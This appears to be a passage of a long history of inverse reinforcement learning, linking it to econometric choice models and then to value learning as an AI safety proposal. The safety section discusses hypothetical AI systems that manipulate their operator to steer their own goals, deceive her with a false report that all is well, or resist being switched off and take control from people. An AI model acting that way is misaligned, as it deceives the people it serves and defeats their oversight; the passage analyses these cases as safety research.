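so pᵢ is proportional to exp(θ·fᵢ). This is the logit choice rule applied to whole routes, with θ as the reward weights. A computer finds θ by comparing the driver's feature totals with those the model predicts, raising the weight of any feature she uses more than predicted, and repeating until they match.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS recorded more than 100,000 miles of their driving over 12 weeks, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The 22 features described road types, speeds, lane counts and turns. The researchers fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations.

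| Model | Share of the route predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Logit rule at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

*Maximum margin planning*, a 2006 method, looks for weights that make the demonstrated route clearly better than the alternatives. The maximum entropy model did significantly better than all the others, but simply assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicted 72% of the distance correctly. The test trips went to many destinations, so the weights carried over from one goal to another, but only for the same drivers on the same roads.

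Ramachandran and Amir used the logit rule at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate its weakness with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. There are two equally good options at the start, so the rule gives the separate route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. (Rust's equations do too if there is no discounting, because they count having two ways to continue as an advantage.) Equal thirds are not always more realistic, because most drivers would probably think of the two overlapping routes as one if they differed only in which side of a small square they pass.

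### The causal entropy correction

In the taxi model, actions have predictable results, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the street to the left. For environments with chance events, the 2008 paper used an approximation that weights each action by the average of exp(reward) over everything that might follow, which gives too much weight to lucky outcomes.

Suppose one road always has a reward of 0, and another has a reward of 2 or −2 with equal probability. Both average 0. But the average of e² and e⁻² is 3.76, compared with e⁰ = 1 for the safe road, so the approximation predicts that a driver takes the risky road 79% of the time. If she actually takes each road half the time, an observer who uses the approximation will conclude that the risky road has a hidden drawback worth 1.3, when she is actually indifferent.

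In 2010 Ziebart replaced ordinary entropy with *causal entropy*. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the ordinary entropy of a journey includes both the randomness of the agent's choices and the randomness of what happens next. Maximising this total favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy includes only the randomness of the choices, given what the agent knows when she makes each one. The probability of an action then depends on the average of the future values instead of the average of their exponentials, and the model predicts that the driver will choose each road half the time. When actions have certain outcomes, both entropies lead to the same model, so the correction does not affect the taxi results.

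### Do these methods assume a myopic agent?

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) remark in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that many of these methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator. In the maximum entropy formula, a journey's probability depends on the exponential of its total reward. They say this implicitly makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward.

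Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 algorithm works backwards from the destination and adds up every way of continuing before it assigns a probability to a turn. Suppose a taxi driver can take a street that costs 1 now and 5 later, or one that costs 2 now and 1 later. A myopic driver following the logit rule would take the first street 73% of the time. The algorithm compares the total costs, 6 and 3, and predicts that the driver will take the first street 5% of the time. It doesn't discount later costs, so it treats drivers as perfectly patient. Ramachandran and Amir's formula also takes future rewards into account, because Q* includes them.

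The remark holds in the special case where every state has the same value. The next state then makes no difference, so patient and myopic agents with the same reward behave alike. Some reward with this property always fits the choices, so a myopic explanation is available, as it was for Harold Zurcher, but the methods do not assume it. Potential shaping can produce such a reward. Klassen (2016), in a talk on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that if the potential Φ is the optimal value function, the optimal value after shaping is zero in every state. The shaped reward already accounts for future rewards, so the agent need look only one step ahead.

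Restricting the reward can rule out the myopic explanation. In the taxi model, a mile of motorway has the same reward wherever it is, so nobody can explain a driver's detour by giving each junction its own reward.

### Later algorithms

In 2010 Dvijotham and Todorov avoided the ambiguity by restricting the problem. In their models the agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state and incurs a fixed form of penalty for departing from what would happen without control. The policy then determines both the cost and the value function. As with Rust's assumptions about engine costs, the answer is unique only because the analyst chooses the form of the costs in advance.

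Other researchers kept the entropy method but replaced the list of features with neural networks, which can learn from raw data what matters for the reward. In Gleave and Toyer's account, *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) learned rewards in grid worlds from images, while *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) and a later method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning handled simulated robots with continuous movements. By 2022 causal entropy was the most popular basis for inverse reinforcement learning. Neural networks remove the need to choose features by hand, but those features had also narrowed down the possible rewards. Gleave and Toyer warn that rewards which fit the same demonstrations can lead to different behaviour in states the expert never visited. They suggest addressing this by asking people to compare options, although this requires more work from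 those people.

Neuroscientists returned to Russell's goal of explaining how animals and people behave and, like him, took into account what the agent senses. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) presents a method for inferring an agent's beliefs along with its rewards. The method assumes that the agent knows the basic structure of its task but may be wrong about details, such as how fast it moves. The first test used simulated agents in a neuroscience task that involves catching fireflies in virtual reality.

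## Econometrics and machine learning recognise a shared model, 2010 to 2026

In 2010, Ziebart replaced ordinary entropy with causal entropy and arrived at an equation that Rust had used in 1987 to model decisions about replacing bus engines. Rust had derived it by assuming that decision-makers have tastes an observer cannot see, while Ziebart was looking for the explanation of an expert's behaviour that assumed the least. Kang describes two communities that worked for decades on exactly the same probabilistic model under different names.

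Nobody could have noticed an exact match with Rust's model before 2008, or before 2010 in environments with chance events. Ng and Russell assumed that the expert always acts optimally. Ramachandran and Amir used the logit rule in 2007, but they calculated values as if every choice after the current one would be optimal, whereas Rust's values allow for future taste shocks.

### The equivalence, step by step

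The AI version of the model gives the agent a bonus for being unpredictable. Her entropy in state s, H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is largest when she is equally likely to take every action. She maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + λH(sₜ) ) ],

where λ sets the size of the bonus. Rust's agent gets no bonus, but receives a taste shock along with each reward. To compare the two, let λ be 1 and let the shocks have the standard Gumbel spread and a mean of zero. Kang proves that the two agents then behave identically, and the argument can be kept short.

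Start with a single decision. Suppose action a is worth Q(a), including everything that follows. The agent with the bonus chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise Σ p(a)Q(a) − Σ p(a) log p(a). Let S = Σ exp Q(a), and let q(a) = exp Q(a)/S, which is the logit probability. Then Q(a) = log q(a) + log S, so she is maximising

log S − Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)].

The sum on the right is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1, and it is zero only if p and q are the same. She therefore follows the logit rule exactly, and the decision is worth log S to her.

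Applying this in every state gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)].

Rust's agent satisfies the same equations. In his case log S is the average value of the best option once the shocks arrive.

These equations have only one solution. If two guesses for V differ by at most d in any state, the values of Q computed from them differ by at most γd. The new values of V also differ by at most γd, since adding γd to every Q adds exactly γd to the log of the sum. This calculation leaves a true solution unchanged, so if there were two, their largest difference d could be no more than γd and would have to be zero. Both agents therefore have the same V, Q and policy.

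The two agents are therefore equally likely to produce any given record. The probability of a record is the probability of the starting state, times π(a₀|s₀), times the probability of moving from s₀ to s₁ after a₀, and so on. Every factor is the same for both agents, so no record of states and actions, however long, can be evidence for one account over the other.

The conventions about scale and mean are easy to relax. If the shocks are σ times as spread out, the two models match when λ = σ. Choices then depend only on r/σ, which is why van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) set the scale to 1 in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The standard Gumbel distribution has a mean of 0.577. Keeping that mean adds 0.577γ/(1 − γ) to the value of every action, or 5.2 if γ is 0.9, but doesn't change any choice.

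The proof does not depend on a particular reward or environment, so the two models also make the same predictions about a new tax or a new road, provided that neither changes the spread of the shocks or the size of the bonus.

### What the random choices are worth

The two accounts can still disagree about whether someone is better off. In the earlier example, the short road was worth 8 to the commuter and the long road 6.2, and the logit rule had her taking the short road on 86% of mornings. In Rust's account, she takes the long road when she has a good reason, such as a parcel to post. Her shock averages 1.95 on those mornings and 0.15 on the others. The average over all mornings is 0.41, which is also the entropy of an 86–14 split. Rawat and Rust (2026) generalise this in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they say that the entropy term in the economists'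 model equals the average of the rewards an observer cannot see.

Ramachandran and Amir instead treated departures from the best action as mistakes. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) discusses models in which processing information takes effort, so departing from an even split carries a penalty. With two roads and the scale set to 1, the penalty is log 2 minus the entropy of the split.

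If a driverless car took over, it could either always use the short road or choose roads at random in the same proportions as she did. It could not see her parcels, and she would not have to make the effort of deciding.

| Why she takes the long road on 14% of mornings | She drives | Car always takes the short road | Car chooses at random, 86 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons the observer cannot see | 8.15 | 8.00 | 7.74 |
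| A taste for unpredictability | 8.15 | 8.00 | 8.15 |
| Mistakes | 7.74 | 8.00 | 7.74 |
| The effort of deciding | 7.46 | 8.00 | 7.74 |

All four rows fit her record equally well. The car that always takes the short road harms her in the first two rows and helps her in the other two. The car that copies her gives her exactly what she has now if she likes unpredictability, but leaves her 0.41 a morning worse off if she was posting parcels. Copying a person's policy is sure to preserve what that person gets only if the copy can respond to everything the person responded to.

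Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about entropy for its own sake, and few AI researchers would claim that commuters do. These researchers use the entropy bonus to keep a program exploring while it learns, or to choose among policies that fit the data. But someone who infers a commuter's reward in order to help her has to decide why her choices seemed random. The observer could find out by asking her or by looking in the car for parcels. If the post office on the long road closed, her morning route should become more regular under Rust's account, but there would be no reason to expect a change if she simply liked being unpredictable.

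### Two ways to fit the same weights

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that Rust's nested algorithm and Ziebart's causal entropy method also lead to the same estimates, under the further condition that the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(s,a). This equivalence is not obvious, because Rust's algorithm finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable, while Ziebart's method finds weights whose predicted feature totals match the expert's.

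Let F(s) be the discounted feature totals that the model predicts from state s onwards. A small change in θ changes V(s) in proportion to F(s). The log of the probability of a choice is Q(s,a) − V(s), so its derivative with respect to θ is

φ(s,a) + γE[F(s′)] − F(s).

When these are added up along a journey, weighting the decision at step t by γᵗ, each γE[F(s′)] cancels the next step's −F(s) on average, much as terms cancel in potential shaping. This leaves the expert's feature totals minus F(s₀), the totals the model predicts from the same start. The likelihood is highest when that difference is zero, which is Ziebart's condition.

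Zeng and colleagues weight each decision in the likelihood by γᵗ, but Rust counted every month equally, and with equal weights the terms do not cancel exactly. The difference is trivial for buses, because at a discount factor of 0.9999 a decision ten years into the record keeps 99% of its weight. At a discount factor of 0.9, a decision ten steps in keeps only 35%, and the two methods can give different answers when the sample is small or the model is wrong.

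*RL vs IRL; McFadden's Binary Choice*, a set of economics course notes, describes the 2021 paper as showing that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning was a rediscovery of Rust's algorithm. This slightly overstates the result, because the theorem concerns the 2010 causal version with linear rewards, while Rust's algorithm also handles rewards that are not linear in the unknowns.

### A connection that researchers kept finding

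*Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences* (Ermon, Xue and colleagues, 2015) seems to contain the earliest proof that economists' dynamic discrete choice models generalise the maximum entropy model. Ermon, Xue and colleagues used three years of data on livestock herders' movements in Ethiopia to study how pastoralists in East Africa would respond to changes in climate, resources or rules of access. They presented the task to an AI conference as inverse reinforcement learning and solved it with the economists' models. These models are more general partly because their shocks need not follow a Gumbel distribution.

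In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017) observed that Rust's recursion is exactly the one in Ziebart's thesis. They used the connection to bring Hotz and Miller's shortcut into AI. On standard tests, the resulting method was up to five times faster than the maximum entropy method and recovered rewards of the same quality, as long as there were enough demonstrations.

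In 2021, Sanghvi and colleagues extended the comparison to four methods, including Aguirregabiria and Mira's, and wrote that they were making "previously unknown connections". They discuss the 2017 paper, which three of them had written, but their review of related work does not mention the Ethiopian study. In *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, O'Briant (2024) wrote that the two fields had developed "largely in parallel" and that only one other paper had tried to bridge them. That same year, Zeng and colleagues credited the equivalence to 2020 work by Mai and Jaillet. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *Gradients can train reward models*, credited Ermon and colleagues.

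In August 2026 Rust returned to the subject in his survey with Pranjal Rawat. They set out the equivalence in full and call for more exchange between the fields, but their reference list contains none of the four earlier works that the others had credited.

| Work | Earlier work it credits with the connection |
|---|---|
| Sanghvi and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues (2017), for one of the methods |
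| O'Briant | Sanghvi and colleagues (2021) only |
| Zeng and colleagues | Mai and Jaillet (2020) |
| Kang and colleagues | Ermon and colleagues (2015) |
| Rawat and Rust | None of these |

No two rows agree. Rawat and Rust also mention a 2024 paper by Pitombeira-Neto and others that independently derived the logit policy from Gumbel shocks, "rediscovering" the economists' approach. The repeated claims of novelty suggest that people could easily miss the earlier work even when looking for it. However, a missing citation does not prove ignorance, since authors choose what to include, and Rawat and Rust say their review of AI methods is selective.

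### What each field supplied

The economists' main contribution was to identify which assumptions make a reward recoverable. One is that the observer already knows the reward of one "anchor" action, and Geng and colleagues brought this assumption into AI in *Deep PQR* (2020). Their method estimates the policy, uses the anchor to find the value of each action, and then subtracts the part of that value that comes from future rewards, which leaves the action's immediate reward.

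AI researchers had meanwhile run into the same difficulty with robots. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged ant that had learned by matching an expert's pattern of states and actions. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, it failed completely. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which is designed to separate the reward from a shaping potential, produced a reward from which the ant could learn a new way to crawl. But the proof that this separation works applies only when the outcome of every action is certain and the reward depends only on the state. Few economic problems meet those conditions, because people's rewards usually depend on their actions too.

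A 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang combined the two approaches to study readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. A neural network handles the chapter text, which nobody could sort into a short list of states the way Rust sorted mileage. From economics comes the assumption that someone who stops reading receives zero from then on, which fixes the potential that would otherwise be arbitrary. This is plausible for a reader who closes the app and forgets about it, but less so for one who leaves to read a rival's serial.

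O'Briant found a smaller gap in the early AI experiments, in which agents moved about a grid and wind sent 30% of their moves in a random direction. The wind was the same however strong an agent's preferences were, so the agent's errors gave no information about that strength. Taste shocks provide this information because they change an agent's choice more often when it values the options almost equally. O'Briant added such shocks to Abbeel and Ng's method and tested it on grids of 25 squares. It was slightly less accurate than Rust's algorithm but up to 27 times faster.

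Every reward that fits the data differs from log π(a|s) only by potential shaping, so an analyst can use log π(a|s) to compare two policies in the existing environment without any normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues showed how to put valid confidence intervals around such comparisons when π is estimated with flexible machine learning methods. Earlier AI methods generally provided no such intervals, and those from classical economic methods were reliable only if the analyst had chosen the right formula for the reward.

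AI in turn made it possible to fit these models at a much larger scale. Rust's main model estimated two unknown costs from 8,156 decisions. According to Rawat and Rust, a 2024 study of Google Maps fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Zeng and colleagues removed the nesting from Rust's algorithm. Their program alternates between improving the policy by one step and improving the reward by one step, instead of solving the planning problem completely before each change to the reward.

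Kang and colleagues also avoid estimating how actions lead to new states, which is difficult when a state has many parts. Doing without this estimate is hard because a record shows only one next state for each decision, while the Bellman equation concerns the average over all the states that might have followed. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. A perfect model that expects 1 still has an average squared error of 1, entirely due to chance, and a program that minimises this error can lower it by valuing the two states more equally than it should. Kang and colleagues train a second neural network to estimate the average, and use it to subtract the part of the error due to chance. Their method matched or beat the alternatives on Rust's bus problem and on versions with far more state variables, though it still needs an anchor action.

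False beliefs remain a problem for both fields. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn from recorded transitions tacitly assume people expect what actually happens. Such a method would misread the commuter who thinks the short road is closed. An observer who already knows the reward can infer beliefs instead. Rust and three co-authors did this in a 2025 study of professional tennis, where the reward is more obvious than in most human activities because it is reasonable to suppose that a server simply wants to win the game. Given that goal, the choice of where to serve shows what the player believes about the chances.

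### A separate link through Afriat's theorem

The logit equivalence assumes a particular distribution for the shocks. Other researchers came to inverse reinforcement learning from revealed preference theory, which requires no such assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 study by Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak of comments on YouTube. It models users as first choosing how much attention to give, which has a cost, and then acting on what they notice. The study tests whether any combination of reward and attention cost could explain the users' choices and, if so, recovers both. In 2025, Vikram Krishnamurthy connected Afriat's theorem with inverse reinforcement learning. PEARL, an algorithm for estimating consumer demand, draws on the same connection.

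Afriat's theorem provides a test of utility maximisation, because a shopper's purchases can violate its inequalities. A logit model with unrestricted rewards provides no such test, since setting the rewards to log π fits any choice probabilities π.

### Why the fields stayed apart

Vocabulary is the most visible barrier.

| In economics | In AI |
|---|---|
| Conditional choice probability | Policy |
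| Choice-specific value | Q-function |
| Multinomial logit | Softmax |
| Smoothed Bellman equation | Soft Bellman equation |
| Normalising action | Anchor action |
| Reduced-form estimation | Imitation learning |

Some words are more confusing than unfamiliar terms because the two fields use them differently. Rawat and Rust explain in a footnote that "policy" means a tax or regulation to an economist and a decision rule to an AI researcher.

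Differences in vocabulary do not fully explain the separation between the fields, because Russell cited Rust, Sargent, and Keeney and Raiffa in the 1998 abstract that launched the AI version of the problem. The main algorithms of the next decade made little use of those sources. Arora and Doshi's 2018 survey credited Ng and Russell with first noticing the ambiguity of rewards, although Rust had stated it for choice models in 1994 and control engineers had analysed equivalent costs by 1970. Van der Laan and colleagues, who draw heavily on both fields, cite five AI papers when they introduce the ambiguity, the oldest from 1999, and cite Rust for the normalisation that removes it.

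In their 2021 paper on identifiability, the AI researchers Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Kalman, Keeney and Raiffa, and Sargent. Russell's references include all of these except Kalman, so the three researchers may have found the names there. Although they cited the field's founders, they apparently missed a later result. According to Kang and colleagues, they rediscovered a condition that Magnac and Thesmar had published in 2002.

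Histories by economists also have gaps. Rawat and Rust trace inverse optimal control from Kalman in 1964 to studies of human movement in 2010 and 2011, and from there to AI. They do not mention Obermayer and Muckler, who applied Kalman's method to human operators in 1965, or the economists who used inverse control to study savings and central banks. They refer readers to a 2020 review by Ab Azar and others that runs, as its title says, from inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning. Kang's lecture note, from the University of Washington's business school, starts instead from discrete choice, and most students will learn only one of these histories.

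Separate journals and indexes help keep the two fields apart. Rust published in *Econometrica*, while Ermon, Sharma, Sanghvi and their colleagues wrote for AI researchers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, cites dozens of AI papers, but the economics index IDEAS lists only its economics references, so someone following citations there would not find the AI literature.

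Different aims probably mattered more than different vocabulary. Abbeel and Ng wanted a program that drives like the expert, and a wrong reward does no harm to that goal, so they had little use for the economists' work on identification. Economists wanted to forecast responses to new policies and chose problems small enough to solve exactly, which did not require neural networks. Most of the people who joined the two fields had a question from one and data from the other. Ermon and colleagues wanted to forecast behaviour under new rules from a very large dataset, and Lee and colleagues wanted to predict the effect of paywalls from the text of novels. Citations now go in both directions. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (Khwaja and Srivastava, 2026) cites a 2017 AI paper on learning rewards from human comparisons, and the documentation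 of econirl lists both literatures in one bibliography. These are only a few cases, but different aims fit the dates better than vocabulary does, since the fields' terms differed as much in 2015 as in 2000.

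## Value learning as a safety proposal, 2011 to 2019

Around 2011, researchers worried about machines much more capable than Abbeel and Ng's driving program began to hold inferred goals to a higher standard. Such a machine would pursue its goal in situations no demonstrator had faced, where a mistake in the goal could do great damage.

### An agent that is unsure of its own goal

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described an agent that has a probability for each of many possible utility functions instead of one fixed function. In *Value loading*, Dewey gives a rule for choosing its actions. Given evidence e, the agent picks the action a that maximises

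Σ_w p(w | e, a) Σ_u p(u is correct | w) u(w),

where w runs over possible worlds and u over possible utility functions. The agent scores each world by the utility functions that would probably be correct in that world.

*Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this kind of agent with a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's workplace or to her home. There is a 60% chance that she wants it at work and a 40% chance that she wants it at home. Delivering it where she wants it is worth 1 at home and 0.7 at work, which is further away, and delivering it to the wrong place is worth nothing. Flying straight to work is therefore worth 0.42 on average, and flying straight home is worth 0.4. If phoning her first reduces the value by 0.1, asking and then doing what she says is worth 0.42 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.72, so the drone phones, whereas a drone with the fixed goal of delivering to her workplace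 would have no reason to ask.

The danger lies in how the designers define "correct" in the term p(u is correct | w). If it means whichever place she names, the drone can do better by persuading her to name her home, which is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it means the place she wanted before the call, persuading her is worth only 0.3. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) worked out when some types of agent have this incentive to steer their own learning, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that does not. Soares points out that designers cannot simply forbid a system to influence its operator, because every question it asks influences her a little.

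Soares also doubted that people could supply the right training data. If they labelled scenes of happy people as good and scenes of suffering as bad, a system might learn to value anything human-shaped that looks happy, and build puppets, because the data included no puppet labelled as worthless. Even correct labels can stop working when the system's model of the world changes. A system trained to make diamond might recognise it by its carbon atoms, then adopt a better theory of physics that describes only protons, neutrons and electrons, and no longer find any carbon in the world.

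Inferring goals from behaviour avoids the labelling, but a person's reactions to a false report may not reveal what she wants. Soares imagines an operator who asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system could abandon the friend, report that all is well and spend the savings on the operator. She might be happier with everything she then observes, even though she wanted her friend to be safe.

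### Russell's case for uncertain machines

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* condenses Russell's proposal into three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. An earlier version, in slides by Russell (2017), used the word "values" instead of "preferences" and described behaviour as the best source of information rather than the ultimate one.

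The second principle is meant to make the machine accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this with a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10 to her and she knows which. If she never makes mistakes, she allows the plan only when it is good, so waiting is at least as good for the robot as either alternative.

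Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, and the robot gives the plan probability p of being good. Acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1) on average, and waiting is worth 10(p − e).

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Acts at once | Waits, and she never errs | Waits, and she errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Comparing the two formulas shows that the robot gains by waiting only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too certain, and knows that the person is irrational, has less reason to let her switch it off, while one that is too uncertain keeps deferring and is not much use.

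Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served human preferences would take control away from an irrational person. That might be good for her if the robot were right about what she wants. But the robot makes its own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and with a bad model of people it can be 99% sure of something false. The safety argument therefore depends on the robot having a realistic degree of uncertainty.

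### Why a person who is being watched should teach

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two problems with using it for safety. First, a robot that sees a man fetch coffee every morning might learn to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the man's reward instead of its own. Second, the method assumes that the man makes coffee efficiently, which is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare beans are.

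"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) defines a game between a person and a robot. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for the next state that depend on both players' actions. The reward depends on the state, both actions, and θ, a number or list of numbers describing what the person wants. The first state and θ are drawn at random at the start, and only the person sees θ. At each step both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. Both gain if the robot finds out θ, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being told to.

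Their example has two rounds. The person first makes two items, which can be two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person working alone would make two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, and one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Suppose that θ is 0.49 and the robot assumes she acts as if she were alone:

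| She makes | Worth | Robot's average estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Giving up 0.02 in the first round gains her 4.1 in the second. More generally, she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554), because 1 + 50 is then at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ). The robot then wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, but the mistake is harmless here because making 50 of each is its best choice for every θ in that range.

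In a larger test, a simulated person guided a robot around a grid, and the robot inferred the reward by the maximum entropy method. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did significantly better after demonstrations designed to teach than after those that collected the most reward. A person collecting the most reward goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little about the other squares, while a person who is teaching also visits the second-best area.

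Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with a hidden state, the kind Boutilier had used for interviews. The result assumes the person and the robot can agree on their policies before the person learns θ. Real people won't follow a policy that a computer has worked out for them, so the robot has to guess whether it is watching a lesson or ordinary behaviour. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the two ways of guessing wrong. In any game where both players have the same payoff, they do better when the person teaches and the robot expects ordinary behaviour than when the person behaves ordinarily and the robot expects a lesson.

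### Doughnuts, temptation and closed shops

Teaching departs from ordinary optimal behaviour in a way that helps the observer, but most departures do not help. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random noise will predict her smoking well but infer that she wants to smoke.

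They built false beliefs and temptation into the model of the agent. They modeled temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full size, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. With the usual discount factor γ, their preference between the two sums would stay the same as the dates approached.

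In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. She had already ignored an identical doughnut shop nearer her starting point. Suppose that k is 1, the cafe is worth 24 and a doughnut is worth 10:

| Option | Steps away at the start | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop | 3 | 2.50 | – |
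| Second doughnut shop | 4 | 2.00 | 10 |
| Cafe, by the short route | 6 | 3.43 | 8 |
| Cafe, by a longer route with no doughnuts | 8 | 2.67 | – |

Alice is *naive*, meaning she does not foresee that she will change her mind, so she takes the short route and ends up with a doughnut. Beth has the same tastes but is *sophisticated*. She knows she would give in on the short route, so she compares the long route with the first doughnut shop and takes the long route.

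The program of Evans and colleagues uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of agent could have produced an observed route. Several combinations often fit. For example, if a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. When an agent chose doughnuts on two trips and the cafe on one, the program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, while a model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

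Evans and colleagues then showed people the same routes. A group of 120 people who knew that the agent was well informed, and had seen it choose the cafe before, rated temptation as the best explanation. Other people, who did not know this, agreed with the program on the three most plausible of four explanations. Of the 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought that the agent preferred the cafe, which is within the 7-point margin of error of an even split. Agreement with people shows only that the program shares their assumptions about temptation, which could be wrong.

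### What more data cannot fix

A program that allows for temptation and false beliefs can still fail if people depart from its model in some other way. In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans described how an observer could misjudge an agent's possible actions, information or long-term plans. If the observer wrongly thinks someone could have done something, he may infer that she strongly dislikes it. If she walks to a cafe that has already closed, he may infer that she likes walks. If she keeps forgetting her password, he may infer that she enjoys resetting it.

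They tested one such error with a simulated woman who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting only delays the reward. After six days of her putting it off, a model that allowed only random mistakes gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task. When she finally did it, the model treated her whole record as noise, and its estimate of her goal was little more certain than at the start. A model that also allowed hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that she did not care.

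Long-term plans make people's values hard to infer even without biases. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which he enjoys boring work predicts 99% of his days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors about how he pursues it could easily score lower, so selecting the model that predicts best would select the wrong goal. Most online records make this worse because they are short snapshots of many different people, and Steinhardt and Evans point to econometrics on the difficulty of learning about individuals from such data. For example, if a candidate gains 2 points between two polls of different people, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away.

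Better records would help with some of these problems, but in 2015 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the core problem would remain even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. *What is ambitious value learning?* uses the same sort of idealisation, in which a method may be hopelessly impractical as long as it defines the right behaviour. The table would let a machine predict and imitate the person perfectly. To do better than the person, the machine would have to identify which entries are mistakes, and the table does not mark them.

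### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this difficulty into a theorem with their split of a person into a planner and a reward. The commuter who loves the view and her view-hating opposite are only two of the pairs that produce the habit of taking the long road:

| Planner | Reward | What a machine that maximises this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses what is best for her | Likes the view | Plan scenic routes |
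| Chooses what is worst for her | Hates the view | Keep her away from views |
| Ignores the reward and always does what she in fact does | Zero everywhere | Nothing in particular |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, otherwise 0 | Copy her, mistakes included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, otherwise 0 | Anything except what she would do |

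Observing her behaviour cannot separate these pairs, and the possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the earlier result that, if a machine knows nothing about the reward, any policy it follows will do at least half as badly as the worst possible case under some reward.

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for any pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. Each of the last three pairs in the table can be built from the policy with a few more instructions, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.

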